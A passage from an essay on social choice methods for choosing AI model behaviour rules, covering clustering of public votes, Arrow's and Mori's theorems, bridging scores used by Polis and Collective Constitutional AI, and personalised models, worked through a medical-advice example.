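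They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The result was three rankings, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent. The ranking with the most weight protects children and pregnant women. The second protects doctors, executives and other law-abiding or high-status people, at the expense of children and pregnant women. A single average would hide this second view, which is a good reason to look for clusters in votes on AI behaviour.

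However, the 26 per cent is a share of comparisons, not of people. The mixture model draws a new ranking for every comparison, so one person could protect children in one dilemma and executives in the next. The prediction test also covered only the language models' choices. Several rankings need not mean several sets of values. For four of the seven language models, the mixture model found more than one ranking of American cities by population, although that question has a correct answer. One language model placed Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one, which shows confusion about Denver rather than a difference in values.

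Li and colleagues also found that several rankings predict better than one. On a set of AI responses, their method ordered 75.0 per cent of pairs correctly with four types and 65.5 per cent with one. But the four types were criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, and the researchers had chosen cases where the criteria gave different rankings. The result therefore shows that a mixture model can find types that are known to exist, but not that a given public has them.

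### Tests an organiser can run

An organiser can first check whether one cluster would explain the votes as well as several. She fits a model with a single cluster, uses it to generate artificial voters with the same pattern of missing answers as the real ones, and runs the same clustering program on them. She repeats this many times and compares the silhouette scores of the real and artificial votes. If the real votes score no higher, she has no evidence of separate groups.

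The one-cluster model should allow people to differ by degrees. A simpler check shuffles the votes on each statement among the participants, but this removes every link between statements. Compared with shuffled votes, real votes would appear to form separate clusters just because people who agree with one cautious rule tend to agree with another, even if opinions formed a smooth spectrum.

For rankings, the organiser can compare how well different numbers of types fit. The best single Plackett–Luce type gives the 100 ballots a geometric mean probability of 0.17, hardly better than the one in six from guessing. Three types give 0.34, which is a large gain, but adding types always improves the fit a little, so she should also check the model's predictions on votes left out of the fitting.

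Predicting hidden votes is the most useful test, because it measures how much we can learn about people from their clusters. Suppose the organiser hides each voter's choice between R and A. She gets 60 of the 100 voters right if she guesses the majority's choice for everyone, and all 100 if she works out each voter's group from their other two comparisons and guesses that group's choice. With a longer list, she can hide a fifth of each person's votes, assign people to clusters using the rest, and repeat until she has hidden every vote once.

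She should also resample the voters, as in the check for cycles, and count how often each pair of voters ends up in the same cluster when both are in the sample. If the division is clear, most pairs will be together nearly always or nearly never. Rerunning the program on the same votes with a different random start, as Gelauff did, does not test whether the clusters depend on which voters were sampled. Even a stable result doesn't prove that the clusters are real, because if opinions are spread evenly along a line, the program will cut it near the middle almost every time, and only the people close to the cut will change sides.

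Deleting statements shows whether the clusters depend on the list. In the medical example they depend on it completely:

| Deleted rule | Clusters that remain |
|---|---|
| A | groups 1 and 3 together (65), group 2 (35) |
| R | groups 1 and 2 together (75), group 3 (25) |
| W | groups 2 and 3 together (60), group 1 (40) |

If the organiser removes any one of the three rules, two groups that seemed opposed submit the same ranking, and which two depends on the rule she removes. Three rules are too few to support claims about what kinds of people there are. With a longer list, she should test the clusters by deleting one topic at a time. Ten statements about medical advice influence a Polis map far more than one about privacy, so the clusters may only reflect the topic with the most statements.

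Finally, she can vary the number of clusters and see which conclusions stay the same. If she runs k-means with two clusters on the 100 voters, using the ballots on which each voter agrees with their first two choices, it merges groups 2 and 3. The majority ranking in the merged cluster is W, A, R, so its first choice is the rule that the 25 people in group 3 like least, and the result wouldn't show their objection to warnings. The comparison should include one cluster, even though Polis doesn't offer that option.

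The clusters may pass some of these tests without being separate groups. If opinion forms a continuous spectrum, cutting it into pieces still produces clusters that are fairly stable and predict hidden votes better than the overall average does. To tell the difference, the organiser can also predict the hidden votes from each person's exact position on the map. If position predicts better than cluster membership, people within a cluster differ in ways that membership doesn't capture. She would then do better to publish the map, which shows the spread of opinion, than to name two or three camps.

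## Combining clusters into one ranking

Even if the clusters pass these tests, the organiser still needs one ranking when the assistant has to behave the same way for everyone. She can get it by two-stage aggregation, which combines the votes within each cluster and then combines the clusters' results. In the second stage each cluster acts as a voter, so the problems of combining voters' rankings return.

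### Arrow's theorem with clusters as voters

Arrow's theorem does not require voters to be people. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states it for any finite set of voters and more than two options, and *Graph Aggregation* (2016) states it for "several agents". The proof needs only a ranking from each of them, and a cluster has a ranking once the first stage is over. The theorem therefore applies to the second stage:

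1. Fix at least two clusters, and let each submit one ranking of at least three rules.
2. Suppose the second stage accepts every combination of cluster rankings and always returns a complete and transitive ranking.
3. Suppose it also satisfies the Pareto condition and independence, with clusters as the voters.
4. Then some cluster is a dictator.

Giving larger clusters more weight does not help, because none of Arrow's conditions requires equal weights.

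The same argument applies inside any cluster whose members may disagree about three or more rules. Clustering reduces disagreement but seldom removes it, so the first stage usually has to give up one of the conditions too. If both stages met all the conditions except the ban on dictators, one cluster would dictate the final ranking, and one person would dictate that cluster's ranking.

Arrow's theorem also applies to the whole procedure, which turns 100 individual rankings into one, no matter how the program forms the clusters. Clustering itself tends to violate independence, because a program sorts people by all their answers. A voter's opinion of A can determine which cluster she joins, and so affect the order of R and W.

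The argument depends on several assumptions, and an organiser may be able to avoid one of them:

- With only two rules, a majority vote works at both stages.
- The clusters' rankings may be single-peaked along one line. A majority vote weighted by cluster size then gives no cycle if the number of voters is odd. This is more plausible for a few broad clusters than for thousands of individuals, but the three groups in the medical example don't fit a line.
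- Clusters may pass on more than a ranking. If each reports its head-to-head totals, the organiser can add them up. But the sums are the same as if she had never formed clusters, so the cycle remains.
- The second stage may give up independence, for instance by using the Borda count. This avoids Arrow's theorem, but the result then depends on where the boundaries between clusters lie.

### Three clusters, two clusters

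In the medical example, the three groups are perfect clusters, and weighting each cluster's ranking by its number of members reproduces the original cycle. Giving the clusters equal weight also produces the cycle, because two clusters then outvote one in each head-to-head contest.

With two clusters of unequal size, a cycle is impossible. The larger one wins every contest on which the two disagree, so it is a dictator in Arrow's sense. The result depends on which groups the program has merged:

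| Clusters | Majority vote at both stages | Borda count at both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Groups 1, 2 and 3 separate | cycle | W, R, A |
| Groups 1 and 2 merged (75), group 3 (25) | R, W, A | W, R, A |
| Groups 1 and 3 merged (65), group 2 (35) | R, W, A | R, A, W |
| Groups 2 and 3 merged (60), group 1 (40) | W, A, R | A, W, R |

When groups 2 and 3 form one cluster, the cluster submits group 2's ranking (W, A, R) and outvotes group 1 by 60 to 40. The final ranking is the one that 35 of the 100 voters wanted, and group 3's 25 votes helped it win.

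An organiser might hope that the data would at least determine the right merger. But every two of the groups disagree on two of the three pairs, so no two groups are closer to each other than to the third. Consider k-medoids, a relative of k-means in which each cluster's centre has to be one of the actual ballots. It looks for the centres that minimise the total distance from voters to their nearest centre, and here the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. The best centres are the rankings of groups 1 and 2. Each of the 25 members of group 3 is then at distance 2 from both centres, for a total cost of 50 whichever cluster they join. (Merging groups 1 and 2 would cost 70.)

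So a tie-break inside the program decides whether the assistant refuses or answers with a warning. If the program tossed a coin for each member of group 3, R would come first about 79 per cent of the time and W about 11 per cent, and the rest of the time the clusters would be equal in size. The k-means run in the discussion of clusters avoids the tie by merging groups 2 and 3. This is a poor reason for choosing W, since the groups merge only because k-means squares distances and so gives the cluster sizes a different role.

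The Borda count does even worse in one respect, since any of the three rules can win. If groups 1 and 3 merge, their members give R 105 points, A 50 and W 40, so the cluster submits R, A, W. Counted 65 times and added to group 2's ballots, this gives R 130 points, A 100 and W 70. The warning, which wins when the organiser counts everyone directly, now comes last. This happens because the cluster's ranking doesn't record that its members preferred A to W by only ten points.

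### A theorem about gerrymandering

An analyst who picks the clusters can change the final ranking, much as politicians gerrymander by drawing electoral districts to change who wins. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, asks whether any method of combining rankings prevents this. The test is representative consistency, a condition that Chambers introduced in 2008. The analyst applies a method within each cluster, replaces every member's ballot with the cluster's result, and applies the same method to the new ballots. The method is representatively consistent if the final result is always the same as it would be without clusters, however she divides the voters.

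Mori proves that, with four or more options, no method of combining rankings meets all four of these conditions:

- representative consistency
- weak Pareto, another name for the Pareto condition
- anonymity: the result does not depend on who cast which ballot
- neutrality: the method treats all options alike.

The theorem assumes that ballots and results may contain ties, and that the method works for every finite group of people drawn from a countably infinite pool.

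The theorem does not assume independence, so it also applies to methods that violate it. The Borda count, for example, satisfies weak Pareto, anonymity and neutrality, so it must violate representative consistency.

A small example gives the idea of the proof. Add a fourth rule to the medical example, Q, under which the assistant first asks about the user's situation. Take three voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
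|---|---|
| 1 | R, W, A, Q |
| 2 | A, Q, R, W |
| 3 | W, R, Q, A |

The proof starts from a theorem by Chambers. If a method is anonymous and representatively consistent, and adopts any ranking that everyone shares, it must ignore how many people submit each ranking. This is already a serious drawback, because a ranking with 99 supporters counts no more than a ranking with one.

Voter 3's ranking is the exact reverse of voter 2's. Suppose that a ranking and its reverse cancel out, leaving all four rules tied. If voters 2 and 3 form a cluster, its combined ranking is then a complete tie. Voter 1's ranking and its reverse would produce the same tie, so adding voter 1 is equivalent to repeating her ranking, which has no effect. All four rules therefore remain tied.

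Voters 1 and 2 could instead form a cluster. Swapping R with A, and W with Q, turns each of their ballots into the other, so neutrality requires R to tie with A, and W with Q. Both voters prefer R to W and A to Q, so by Pareto the cluster ranks R and A level at the top, with W and Q level below them. The cluster and voter 3 both rank R above Q, so by Pareto the final result must too, but the other division of the same voters gave a tie. When a ranking is combined with its reverse, neutrality would also allow the middle two options to be placed above or below the outer two. Mori derives a contradiction in both of these cases as well.

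With three or fewer options, some methods meet all four conditions. Mori calls them rank priority rules. One places at the top every option that anybody ranks first, then removes those options and repeats with the rest. The other works upwards from the bottom in the same way, starting with every option that anybody ranks last. In the medical ballots, each of R, W and A is somebody's first choice and somebody's last, so both methods produce a three-way tie.

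They are also very sensitive to single voters. If 99 people ranked the rules R, W, A and one person ranked them W, A, R, the first method would tie R and W for first place. The second would put W alone at the top, even though 99 people ranked R above it. An organiser with three rules can therefore get a result that doesn't depend on the clusters, but she could hardly use it.

### Whether ratings avoid the theorem

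Asking people how strongly they prefer each option does not help if each person's scale has its own zero and unit. Mori proves a second version of the theorem for such preferences, and it needs only three options. This version covers the common method of having everyone score the options using the whole scale from 0 to 10, then adding up the points.

The ratings in the discussion of ballots show how this method fails. In the case where group 1 rates W at 1, adding everyone's points gives R 625, A 425 and W 390. If groups 2 and 3 are merged into one cluster, their points total 425 for A, 350 for W and 225 for R. Stretching these totals to fill the scale gives ratings of 10, 6.25 and 0. Counting those ratings 60 times and adding group 1's points gives A 600, W 415 and R 400, so R falls from first place to last.

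If the clusters passed on their unstretched totals, the sums would be the same however people were divided into clusters. But adding unstretched points requires one person's points to be comparable with another's, which Mori's theorems do not assume. When utilities are comparable, conditions like representative consistency do not cause this problem. In 1984, Blackorby and Donaldson used such a condition to single out several utilitarian ways of ranking outcomes.

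The theorem has other limits. It guarantees only that, for every method meeting the other three conditions, some division of the voters changes the result for some ballots. Other divisions may leave it unchanged. In the table above, the Borda count gives W, R, A both without clusters and when groups 1 and 2 merge. Mori also requires the result to stay the same under every possible division, including absurd ones, whereas an organiser who commits to a clustering program in advance can't draw boundaries at will. She still has to choose the program, the number of clusters and the tie-break, but she can check how much these choices matter by counting the same ballots under several divisions.

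### Scores that reward agreement across clusters

Practitioners usually ask people whether they agree with statements, then favour the statements that every cluster accepts. This approach is called bridging. They seldom combine clusters' rankings by majority vote.

Polis uses group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated share of each cluster that agrees. Small and colleagues estimate the share as

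(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted).

The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing extreme estimates. A cluster with no votes yet counts as ½, and one in which all ten voters agree counts as 11/12. Passing counts as a vote, so it lowers the score as much as disagreeing does.

Max-min bridging instead scores a statement by its lowest level of agreement in any group. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, compare it to the egalitarian idea of judging a society by how its worst-off member fares, with groups in place of individuals.

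Both methods give each statement a number, so they always produce an order without cycles. If the clusters are fixed, the order of two statements also depends only on the votes on those two. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the ballots record agreement, not rankings. But the order can depend heavily on the clusters.

Suppose statement s is that the assistant should add a warning to all medical information, and statement t is that it should mention when experts disagree. In groups 1, 2 and 3, the shares who agree with s are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The share who agree with t is 0.7 in each group. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, the scores are:

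| Clusters | Group-aware consensus: s | Group-aware consensus: t | Max-min: s | Max-min: t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Three separate groups | 0.243 | 0.343 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Groups 1 and 2 merged | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Groups 1 and 3 merged | 0.602 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Groups 2 and 3 merged | 0.585 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

When groups 1 and 2 merge, group 3 remains a separate cluster and its low agreement reduces the score for s to 0.27, so t comes first. If the votes stay the same but groups 2 and 3 merge instead, the average agreement with s in the new cluster is (35 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.3) / 60 = 0.65. Multiplying this by group 1's 0.9 gives 0.585, so s comes first.

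Max-min bridging favours t in every row with more than one cluster, but its ranking can still depend on which groups are merged. If 0.6 of each group agreed with t, s would win by 0.65 to 0.60 with groups 2 and 3 merged, but lose by 0.30 to 0.60 with groups 1 and 2 merged.

Multiplication also makes scores hard to compare between exercises. Statement t's support stays the same, but its score falls from 0.70 with one cluster to 0.49 with two and 0.343 with three. Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial Media*, write that group-aware consensus captures a crucial goal but is, as far as they know, "largely ad hoc". They mention an alternative, weighting each group by the square root of its size, which is a compromise between counting people equally and counting groups equally.

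Konya and colleagues acknowledge that max-min bridging ignores the size of groups and lets the least agreeable one determine the score. They therefore propose a more general score, an average of the groups' levels of agreement in which a group has the weight

e^(α × (b − a)) × n^β.

Here a is the group's agreement, b is the lowest agreement in any group, and n is the group's share of the population. A larger α gives more weight to the groups that agree least, and a larger β gives more weight to large groups. For the three separate groups, the settings change the score of s as follows, while t stays at 0.70:

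| α | β | Meaning | Score of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | overall agreement | 0.75 |
| 0 | ½ | square-root weights | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | all groups count equally | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | more weight on groups that agree least | 0.35 |
| very large | 0 | max-min bridging | 0.30 |

The formula does not determine which settings are right, and Konya and colleagues call this an open question. With α = 0 and β = 1, the score equals overall agreement, so the clusters no longer affect the result or protect anyone.

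### Why protect clusters at all

Small and colleagues defend group-aware consensus as protection against the tyranny of the majority. It can protect a minority in some cases. If all 75 members of groups 1 and 2 agreed with a statement and all 25 members of group 3 rejected it, its overall agreement would be 75 per cent. A ranking by overall agreement would place it above t, which has substantial support in every group. Group-aware consensus would give the first statement a score near zero.

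Protecting minorities in this way requires identifying them first, so the result depends on the clusters. This dependence is a defect when the clusters are arbitrary. For example, an organiser who merges group 3 with group 2 removes most of group 3's protection without deciding that group 3 deserves less.

Statements could also win support everywhere by being vague, which would postpone disagreement until somebody has to apply them. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They had language models act as different raters, and measured a statement's ambiguity by how much the raters disagreed about what it would permit or prohibit in particular cases. In two large public discussions, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. They seemed to soften strong agreement without winning over opponents. This is somewhat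 reassuring, though simulated raters may miss misunderstandings that real users would have.

Minorities can also be protected without dividing voters into clusters. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the scores used by Polis and by Remesh, a similar platform, consider only some prespecified groups. They propose the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Any set containing a fraction p of the voters may block an option if its members all prefer more than a fraction 1 − p of the options to it. The core consists of the options that no set of voters can block.

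In the medical example, W is the only option in the core:

- Group 2, with 35 per cent of the voters, prefers two-thirds of the options (W and A) to R. This exceeds 65 per cent, so group 2 can block R.
- Group 1, with 40 per cent, prefers two-thirds of the options (R and W) to A. This exceeds 60 per cent, so group 1 can block A.
- Group 3, with 25 per cent, prefers two-thirds of the options (A and R) to W, but would need more than 75 per cent.
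- Groups 1 and 3 together, with 65 per cent, prefer one-third of the options (R) to W, but would need more than 35 per cent.

No clustering program can change this result, because the core is defined over every possible set of voters, but changing the list of options can. Suppose the organiser adds the apologetic refusal R′, which everyone ranks directly below R. Groups 1 and 3 then prefer half the options to W and can block it. Group 2 can no longer block R, so R becomes the only option in the core. Chooi and colleagues say that the distribution of options must be broadly acceptable to the voters, since it determines how much influence each set of voters has. An organiser who uses the core therefore has to justify the list of options rather than the clusters.

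### Bridging scores in practice

Anthropic used group-aware consensus in Collective Constitutional AI, its 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project. The 1,002 participants were a representative sample of American adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers started with 21 statements of their own. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add statements, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

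Moderators removed statements that were duplicated, hateful, irrelevant or incomprehensible, leaving 275. They judged one statement, that the AI should report illegal activity, irrelevant because the model had no means of doing so. Polis then divided the participants into two clusters. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

The researchers still had to decide how many statements to include. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they wanted the new one to be a similar length because their training method was known to work with the existing one. Two people separated the public's statements into distinct ideas by hand, and the team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 ideas. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.

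Since neither factor in the product can exceed 1, every statement that qualified had an estimated agreement of at least 72.3 per cent in both clusters. This is strong, broad support if the two clusters are the divisions that matter. If agreement were equal across clusters, the same threshold would require about 90 per cent in each of three clusters, compared with 85 per cent in each of two. Anthropic fixed the number of ideas, not the score, so a third cluster would not have shortened the constitution, but it could have changed which statements went into it. Gelauff found that Polis's reported number of clusters often differs from a recalculation, so this is a practical concern.

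Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and performed equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the topic positively where the other model refused. These results show that a developer can train a capable model on publicly chosen rules. They don't test the scoring method, because the researchers didn't train a model on statements chosen in another way and had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution.

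Konya and colleagues used max-min bridging to write policies for AI assistants on medical advice, on wars and conflicts, and on vaccines. Each policy took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans. For medical advice, the process went as follows:

1. About 250 people learned about the issue, proposed policies and voted on one another's answers. A program estimated the votes they had not cast.
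2. The researchers selected the answers with the highest max-min agreement across groups defined by traits such as age, religion, race and political party. GPT-4 turned them into draft clauses, and the researchers picked a small set of these.
3. Doctors and other experts revised the policy, and another 250 people commented on it.
4. A new sample of 1,000 people voted on the result.

Overall support was 75 per cent for the medical policy, 81 per cent for the policy on wars and 78 per cent for the one on vaccines. In the least supportive demographic group, support was 70, 75 and 72 per cent respectively. One medical clause, similar to the warning in the running example, requires the assistant always to state that it is not a qualified medical professional, and 81 per cent supported it. This does not show that 81 per cent would prefer a warning to a refusal or a plain answer, because nobody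 asked them to compare the three.

The figures for demographic groups are also weaker evidence of consensus than they look. Suppose the 25 members of group 3 were spread evenly across ages, religions and parties, and all of them rejected a policy that everyone else supported. Support would then be 75 per cent in every demographic group, and max-min bridging would not detect the division. Using demographic groups protects people whose opinions follow their demographic traits, but protecting a minority defined only by its opinions requires latent clusters, whose boundaries are uncertain.

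Adding more groups causes the opposite problem. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues describe their 2024 work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They warn that, with many demographic groups, max-min bridging will exclude a statement that bridges the main divide just because a program predicts, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup dislikes it. They therefore also accepted statements selected by a version of the method behind Community Notes, the feature on X that adds context to posts. This method estimates each person's position on a scale of opinion and how far each statement leans to one side, then favours statements that are more popular than their lean would explain. In a direct vote by participants, the final statements had at least 84 per cent agreement on each side.

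Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, compared Polis's cluster analysis with other methods of reducing a discussion to a few comments. One came from social choice theory and aimed to represent all perspectives. Another came from argumentation theory and aimed to keep each perspective consistent. In a randomised trial on a nationally representative American sample, participants judged how well the summary represented their concerns, and the social choice method consistently did better than Polis's.

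This is good evidence that people can feel represented without clusters. But a summary can include a comment for each point of view, while an organiser who needs a single default has to choose one. People who liked seeing their opinion in a summary might still object to the rule that wins.

### Voters who change clusters

Two-stage aggregation also lets voters gain by misreporting their preferences to change which cluster they are placed in. Suppose the organiser runs k-medoids with two clusters, and the program breaks ties by placing group 3 with group 2. The result is W, A, R, so the rule that group 3 likes least comes first. If 11 members of group 3 instead report R, A, W rather than A, R, W, their new ballot differs from group 1's on only one pair and from group 2's on all three, so the program moves them into group 1's cluster. That cluster now has 51 members and puts R first, which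 these 11 people prefer to W. The example also shows how clustering violates independence, because the order of R and W in the result changes even though every voter still orders them as before.

With group-aware consensus, voters can change a statement's score without changing their votes on it. Suppose 90 of 100 people agree with a statement and ten disagree. If the opponents are spread evenly over two clusters of 50, the score is (46/52)², or about 0.78, which would have passed Anthropic's threshold. If the ten opponents coordinate their votes on other statements so that Polis puts them in a cluster of their own, they come close to having a veto, because the score falls to 91/92 × 1/12, or about 0.08.

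Supporters can use the reverse tactic. Suppose 68 of the 75 people in one cluster agree with s, but only 7 of the 25 in the other. The score is about 0.27. If 20 supporters from the large cluster vote like the small cluster on other statements and the program moves them there, agreement in the small cluster rises to 27 out of 45 and the score rises to 0.51.

Such tactics have a drawback, because people who misreport their opinions of other statements also affect those statements' scores. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) describes this trade-off for yes-or-no votes in general. A false set of answers may bring the collective result closer to the voter's opinion on some issues but not on others. Whether she gains depends on how much she cares about each issue, so someone who cares about only one statement has little to lose.

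The tactics also require information about the clusters, which Polis can provide. Organisers can let participants see the map while they vote, and a more advanced version of the map shows which statements best separate each cluster from the rest. This helps people understand the discussion, but a campaign group can also use it to work out how its supporters should vote to join a cluster. An organiser who plans to act on the scores can hide the map until voting closes, and can also form the clusters from an earlier round of votes, before anyone knows which statements will be close to the threshold.

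## Giving different clusters different rules

An organiser has to combine clusters only if the assistant must treat everyone alike. If it can behave differently for different people, she can stop after the first stage and give each cluster the rule its members prefer. Group 1 gets refusals (R), group 2 gets answers with a warning (W) and group 3 gets plain answers (A). All 100 voters then get their first choice, whereas a single rule can do this for at most 40. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who disagree strongly about where to eat and so go to different restaurants.

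Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent giving each group its own rule, because nobody has to rank R, W and A for the whole public. But there are 27 ways to assign three rules to three groups, and the theorem would apply to a public ranking of these assignments if voters could rank them in any order. If each voter cares only about the rule she gets, however, nobody prefers any other assignment to the one that gives every group its favourite. Separate rules therefore work only to the extent that people don't mind what the assistant does for others.

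Group 1 may well object to separate rules, because its members fear that people who treat themselves will get hurt, including people outside the group. Under separate rules, the AI would refuse group 1's own requests, but the other 60 people could still get the instructions.

### Settings, separate models and sets of policies

The simplest method is to let each user choose R, W or A in a setting. Someone who picks from a fixed menu has no reason to misreport her preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of this for the systems they study: a method is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person her favourite option from a menu that her own report cannot change. A developer can also set different defaults for different groups of users, a possibility OpenAI has raised.

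When differences between clusters are too subtle for a setting, the developer can train a model for each cluster. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains that this is expensive because each set of preferences needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. Cheaper methods train one model for each of a few objectives and blend them, or train a single model that takes the user's weights on the objectives as an input. According to the 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, developers can also adjust a shared model for each user, using a few numbers that describe her and are estimated from a handful of her comparisons.

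In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) skip the clusters and train a small set of weighted reward models. For every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration. For the 100 voters, three models with the groups' rankings and weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 reproduce all three head-to-head votes exactly.

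With only two models, the closest match (by average squared error) gives a weight of 0.6 to the ranking R, W, A and 0.4 to A, W, R. None of the 100 voters holds the second ranking. Users could choose only between a refusal and a plain answer, and the 35 people who like the warning best would not get it. So a set of models can fit the totals fairly well without representing real groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues accept this and don't try to recover the true groups.

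They tested the method on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with scores from models. On new prompts, two to four reward models matched the annotators' divisions better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. The gains tapered off at around six models. The single model is a fairly weak baseline, because it cannot reproduce a 60 to 40 split at all. The experiment also measured only how well the models matched the totals, not whether people would be happier with a model of their own.

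A developer who has such a set can show users several answers side by side, merge them into one, draw one at random, or use the model that fits a user's stated preference. Only the last option gives different people different rules. In the medical example, showing all the answers would make the refusal pointless, since the instructions would appear next to it.

### How few settings can serve a public

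With 50 candidate rules, a developer would want to offer far fewer than 50 settings. One test of a shorter menu is that no majority would prefer a missing rule to everything on it. A menu that passes is called a Condorcet winning set. In the medical example, any two rules pass because only a minority prefers the missing rule to both of the others. That minority is 25 people if the menu leaves out A, 35 if it leaves out W, and 40 if it leaves out R.

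Two options are not always enough, but Charikar, Vetta and colleagues proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that six are, for any number of voters and options. Song, Nguyen and Lin reduced the number to five in *A few good choices* (2025). Whether three or four would always be enough was still an open question as of February 2026, according to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026).

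Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version of the proof:

1. Pick a number t between 0 and 1. There is always a lottery over the options such that, for every option x, at most a share 1 − t of voters would prefer x to the lottery's draw with probability above t. Finding this lottery is the hard step, and it uses a fixed-point theorem.
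2. Draw k options from the lottery to make a menu. Say that the menu serves a voter if it contains an option so high in her ranking that anything she likes better would beat a random draw with probability above t. Each draw fails to do this with probability at most t, so all k draws fail with probability at most t^k.
3. Some menu does at least as well as the average one, so it leaves at most a share t^k of voters unserved.
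4. Anyone who prefers x to the whole menu is either unserved or belongs to the share in step 1. At most 1 − t + t^k of the voters can therefore prefer x.

With k = 5 and t at about 0.67, the limit is 46.5 per cent. With k = 4, the best limit is about 53 per cent, so this proof needs five options to get below half.

The theorem is useful because it requires no clusters. But it protects only majorities, so 46 per cent of the public might prefer a missing rule to all five settings. Proportional methods aim to protect smaller groups. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) describes a method in which a language model helps write five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the American public. In a trial on abortion, three of the five were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The same researchers ran a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. Chooi and colleagues point out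 that a set of statements can represent minorities even if it contains nothing that everyone accepts.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend this method to statements of different lengths. They match each participant to one statement, so that a statement's share of the text equals its share of the people. If a group is large enough to deserve a statement, there must be no alternative that all its members rate at or above some level while they all rate their assigned statements below that level. In four test cases drawn from drug reviews and a Polis discussion, the method beat four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality. GPT-4o wrote the statements and predicted how participants would rate them.

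This condition can be weak when there are few settings. With two settings for the 100 voters, a group needs 50 members to deserve one. If people's ratings follow their rankings, any two of the three rules meet the condition, so the organiser would still have to decide which rule to leave out.

### What people still have to decide together

A user who asks how to treat her own condition takes most of the risk herself. If she asks how to treat her child's condition, the child takes the risk, and her preference for plain answers is no longer enough reason to give her one. The public then needs one rule for such requests, and if the 100 voters rank the options as before, the cycle returns. Wojtowicz and colleagues argue more generally that alignment becomes a problem of social choice whenever an AI system's decisions affect more than one person. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a system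 that the American federal government uses for all its citizens, and compare adopting two systems to splitting the country in two. They also warn that separate AI systems with different goals may come into conflict when they interact.

The public also has to decide what users may choose. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone can be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. The 2026 survey adds that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. This is one reason Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues keep their set of models small. They prove that a developer can remove the models that disagree most with the population and still match the population's divisions fairly closely.

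A vote on a single limit cannot produce a cycle. For example, if only group 1 objects to letting anyone choose plain answers, the option stays by 60 to 40. But three rules allow seven menus, and if people care about what others can choose, a ranking of the menus can contain a cycle, just as a ranking of the rules can.

Giving clusters different rules requires someone to decide which clusters exist. A reasonable first test is whether the clusters are stable and predict people's choices, but *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good average results can hide failures for particular groups. Clusters may also change with the subject, since two people who agree about medical risk can disagree about political satire. For this reason, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises an earlier system whose fixed set of community models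 could not adapt to the full variety of users' questions.

Even with the right clusters, the developer has to match people to them. If it assigned the 100 voters at random, in proportion to the size of the groups, only about 35 would get their first choice, fewer than the 40 who would get it if the assistant always refused. Guessing from age or religion would probably do better than chance, but annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Letting users choose is safer, but many will never open the settings. To pick a default for them, the organiser has to choose between R, W and A for a mixed group, which is the original problem.

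### Disagreement within a cluster

People in one cluster can agree on a general rule but disagree about the details. Suppose the 35 members of group 2 must choose what kind of warning the assistant gives: one brief line (B), a detailed list of risks (D) or advice to call a pharmacist first (P).

| Members of group 2 | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | B | D | P |
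| 12 | D | P | B |
| 9 | P | B | D |

In group 2, B beats D by 23 to 12, D beats P by 26 to 9, and P beats B by 21 to 14, so the group has its own majority cycle.

The organiser could split the cluster again, but the same thing can happen in the smaller clusters. The process is certain to end only when each person has her own cluster, and by then there may be too little data about each person to train a model for her. Splitting also doesn't solve the problem for requests that affect other people.

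### Sen's liberal paradox

Separate rules raise a further problem if people care about each other's settings. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that no method of collective choice can accept every profile, satisfy Pareto, and let at least two people each decide between some pair of options that differ only in a personal matter. The theorem does not assume independence, and it requires the method to produce only a best option, not a full collective ranking.

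Suppose an assistant has an explicit mode, in which it writes sexual fiction, and a strict and a permissive cluster disagree about it. There are three possible outcomes:

- (a) the mode is on for the strict cluster only
- (b) the mode is on for the permissive cluster only
- (c) the mode is on for neither.

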